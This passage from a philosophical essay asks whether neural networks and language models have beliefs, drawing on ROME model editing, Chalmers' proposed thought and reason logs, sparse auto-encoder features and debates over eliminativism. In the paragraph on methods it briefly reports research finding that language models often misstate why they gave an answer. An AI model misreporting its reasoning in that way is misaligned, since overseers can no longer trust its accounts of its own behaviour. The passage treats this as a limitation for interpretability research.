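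Davies thought that distributed networks would fail because their representations of the same thing share no property that could trigger a common mechanism. A network may represent coffee by one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and by another in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give similar representations to words and phrases with similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough to trigger the same mechanism. Her main evidence is ROME, whose edits usually carry over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects.

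She calls this evidence preliminary, and there are reasons to agree. ROME's results are good but imperfect, and she notes that units in distributed networks often serve several purposes, so an edit might even cause catastrophic forgetting. She also discusses Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in layers where tracing doesn't place the fact, but this weakens the evidence more than she acknowledges. If an editor can insert a new answer in almost any layer, a successful edit may create a common factor that wasn't there before.

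The common factors may also be larger or smaller than the beliefs that common sense would pick out. ROME's edits damage other facts about the same subject, which suggests that one mechanism handles everything about that subject. But the edits work in only one direction, so the mechanism also covers less than a whole fact.

Replacing identity with similarity has a further problem, because the similarity that lets a model treat two phrasings alike also causes interference. Paraphrases of a fact should share a mechanism that neighbouring facts don't use, but a model that relies on similarity can separate the two only as well as its representations do. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to belief. One reason for doubt, which she takes from earlier philosophers, is that people use a belief in many kinds of circumstances, whereas tacit knowledge of grammar, for example, does little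 except help them speak.

Chalmers is less concerned with whether each attitude has its own mechanism. He thinks a connectionist system can have beliefs and desires without being built around them, though he notes that Ramsey, Stich and Garon disagree. He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of what an AI system believes, wants and judges probable. The log for a chess program might record that it wants to win, gives a certain queen move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and therefore intends to make the move. A complete log would be infinite, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. The log would therefore have to be limited to active judgments or the most important attitudes.

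An extended version, which Chalmers calls reason logging, would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it. In Clouseau's case, a good reason log would link his conclusion to his belief about the train and not to his belief about the hotel, or the other way round. If researchers could build such a log for a network with shared weights and confirm that it was accurate, they would refute the claim that it makes no sense to ask which belief led to a conclusion in such a network.

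No such log exists. Chalmers expects the project to take decades, and he reviews several methods that might contribute to it. A language model's written reasoning most resembles a reason log because it is already in sentences, but research has found that models often misstate why they gave an answer, as Clouseau also might. Causal tracing can test only for a fact that the experimenter has chosen in advance.

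Sparse auto-encoders come closer to the hidden, discrete coding that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would seriously undermine their argument. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In 2024, researchers applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, only about a hundred of these units were active at a time, and just under half seemed to have an intelligible meaning. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the model, its replies kept returning to the bridge.

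So a model can have a discrete, active state for the Golden Gate Bridge even though none of the model's own units is devoted to it. In 1990, such a state looked like a bare possibility. But this state represents a concept, and a belief needs a whole proposition, such as that the bridge is red. The bridge unit also responded to other bridges, and the interpretations of many units came from Claude. Above all, the method finds patterns in activations, which come and go, so it doesn't show that the weights store each standing belief in a discrete form.

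### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

If the premises were true after all, and people could never gain one belief without losing others at random, common sense would be wrong about something important. But concluding that there are no beliefs would take a further step, and Stich came to think that nobody could justify it.

The step depends on how words refer to things. On a simple description theory, a word like "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything people ordinarily assume about beliefs, and to nothing if nothing fits. Eliminativism then follows easily, but Stich points out that if a few mistakes are enough to make a word refer to nothing, probably nothing in any current theory exists, since every theory contains some mistakes.

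The philosopher William Lycan takes the opposite view. He thinks that "belief" refers vaguely to a real inner state that psychology has yet to describe, and that most of what we say about that state could be wrong. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard phlogiston exists too, because the word would refer to oxygen. They wanted a theory of reference somewhere between the two views.

Stich later called that response a mistake. He now thinks that when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong about the things it posits, there is no correct theory of reference that could settle whether those things exist. Eliminativism would then be neither true nor false. Chalmers says something similar about AI systems. He thinks that "belief" covers several notions and that arguments over which is the real one are partly verbal.

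This may concede too much, because some cases are clear. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* gives the example of quantum physics, which does not vindicate our everyday view of tables and chairs but has not shown that there are none. If people turned out to lose a few stray facts with every lesson, most of us would probably say that beliefs are less secure than we had thought, and we would go on attributing them to people.
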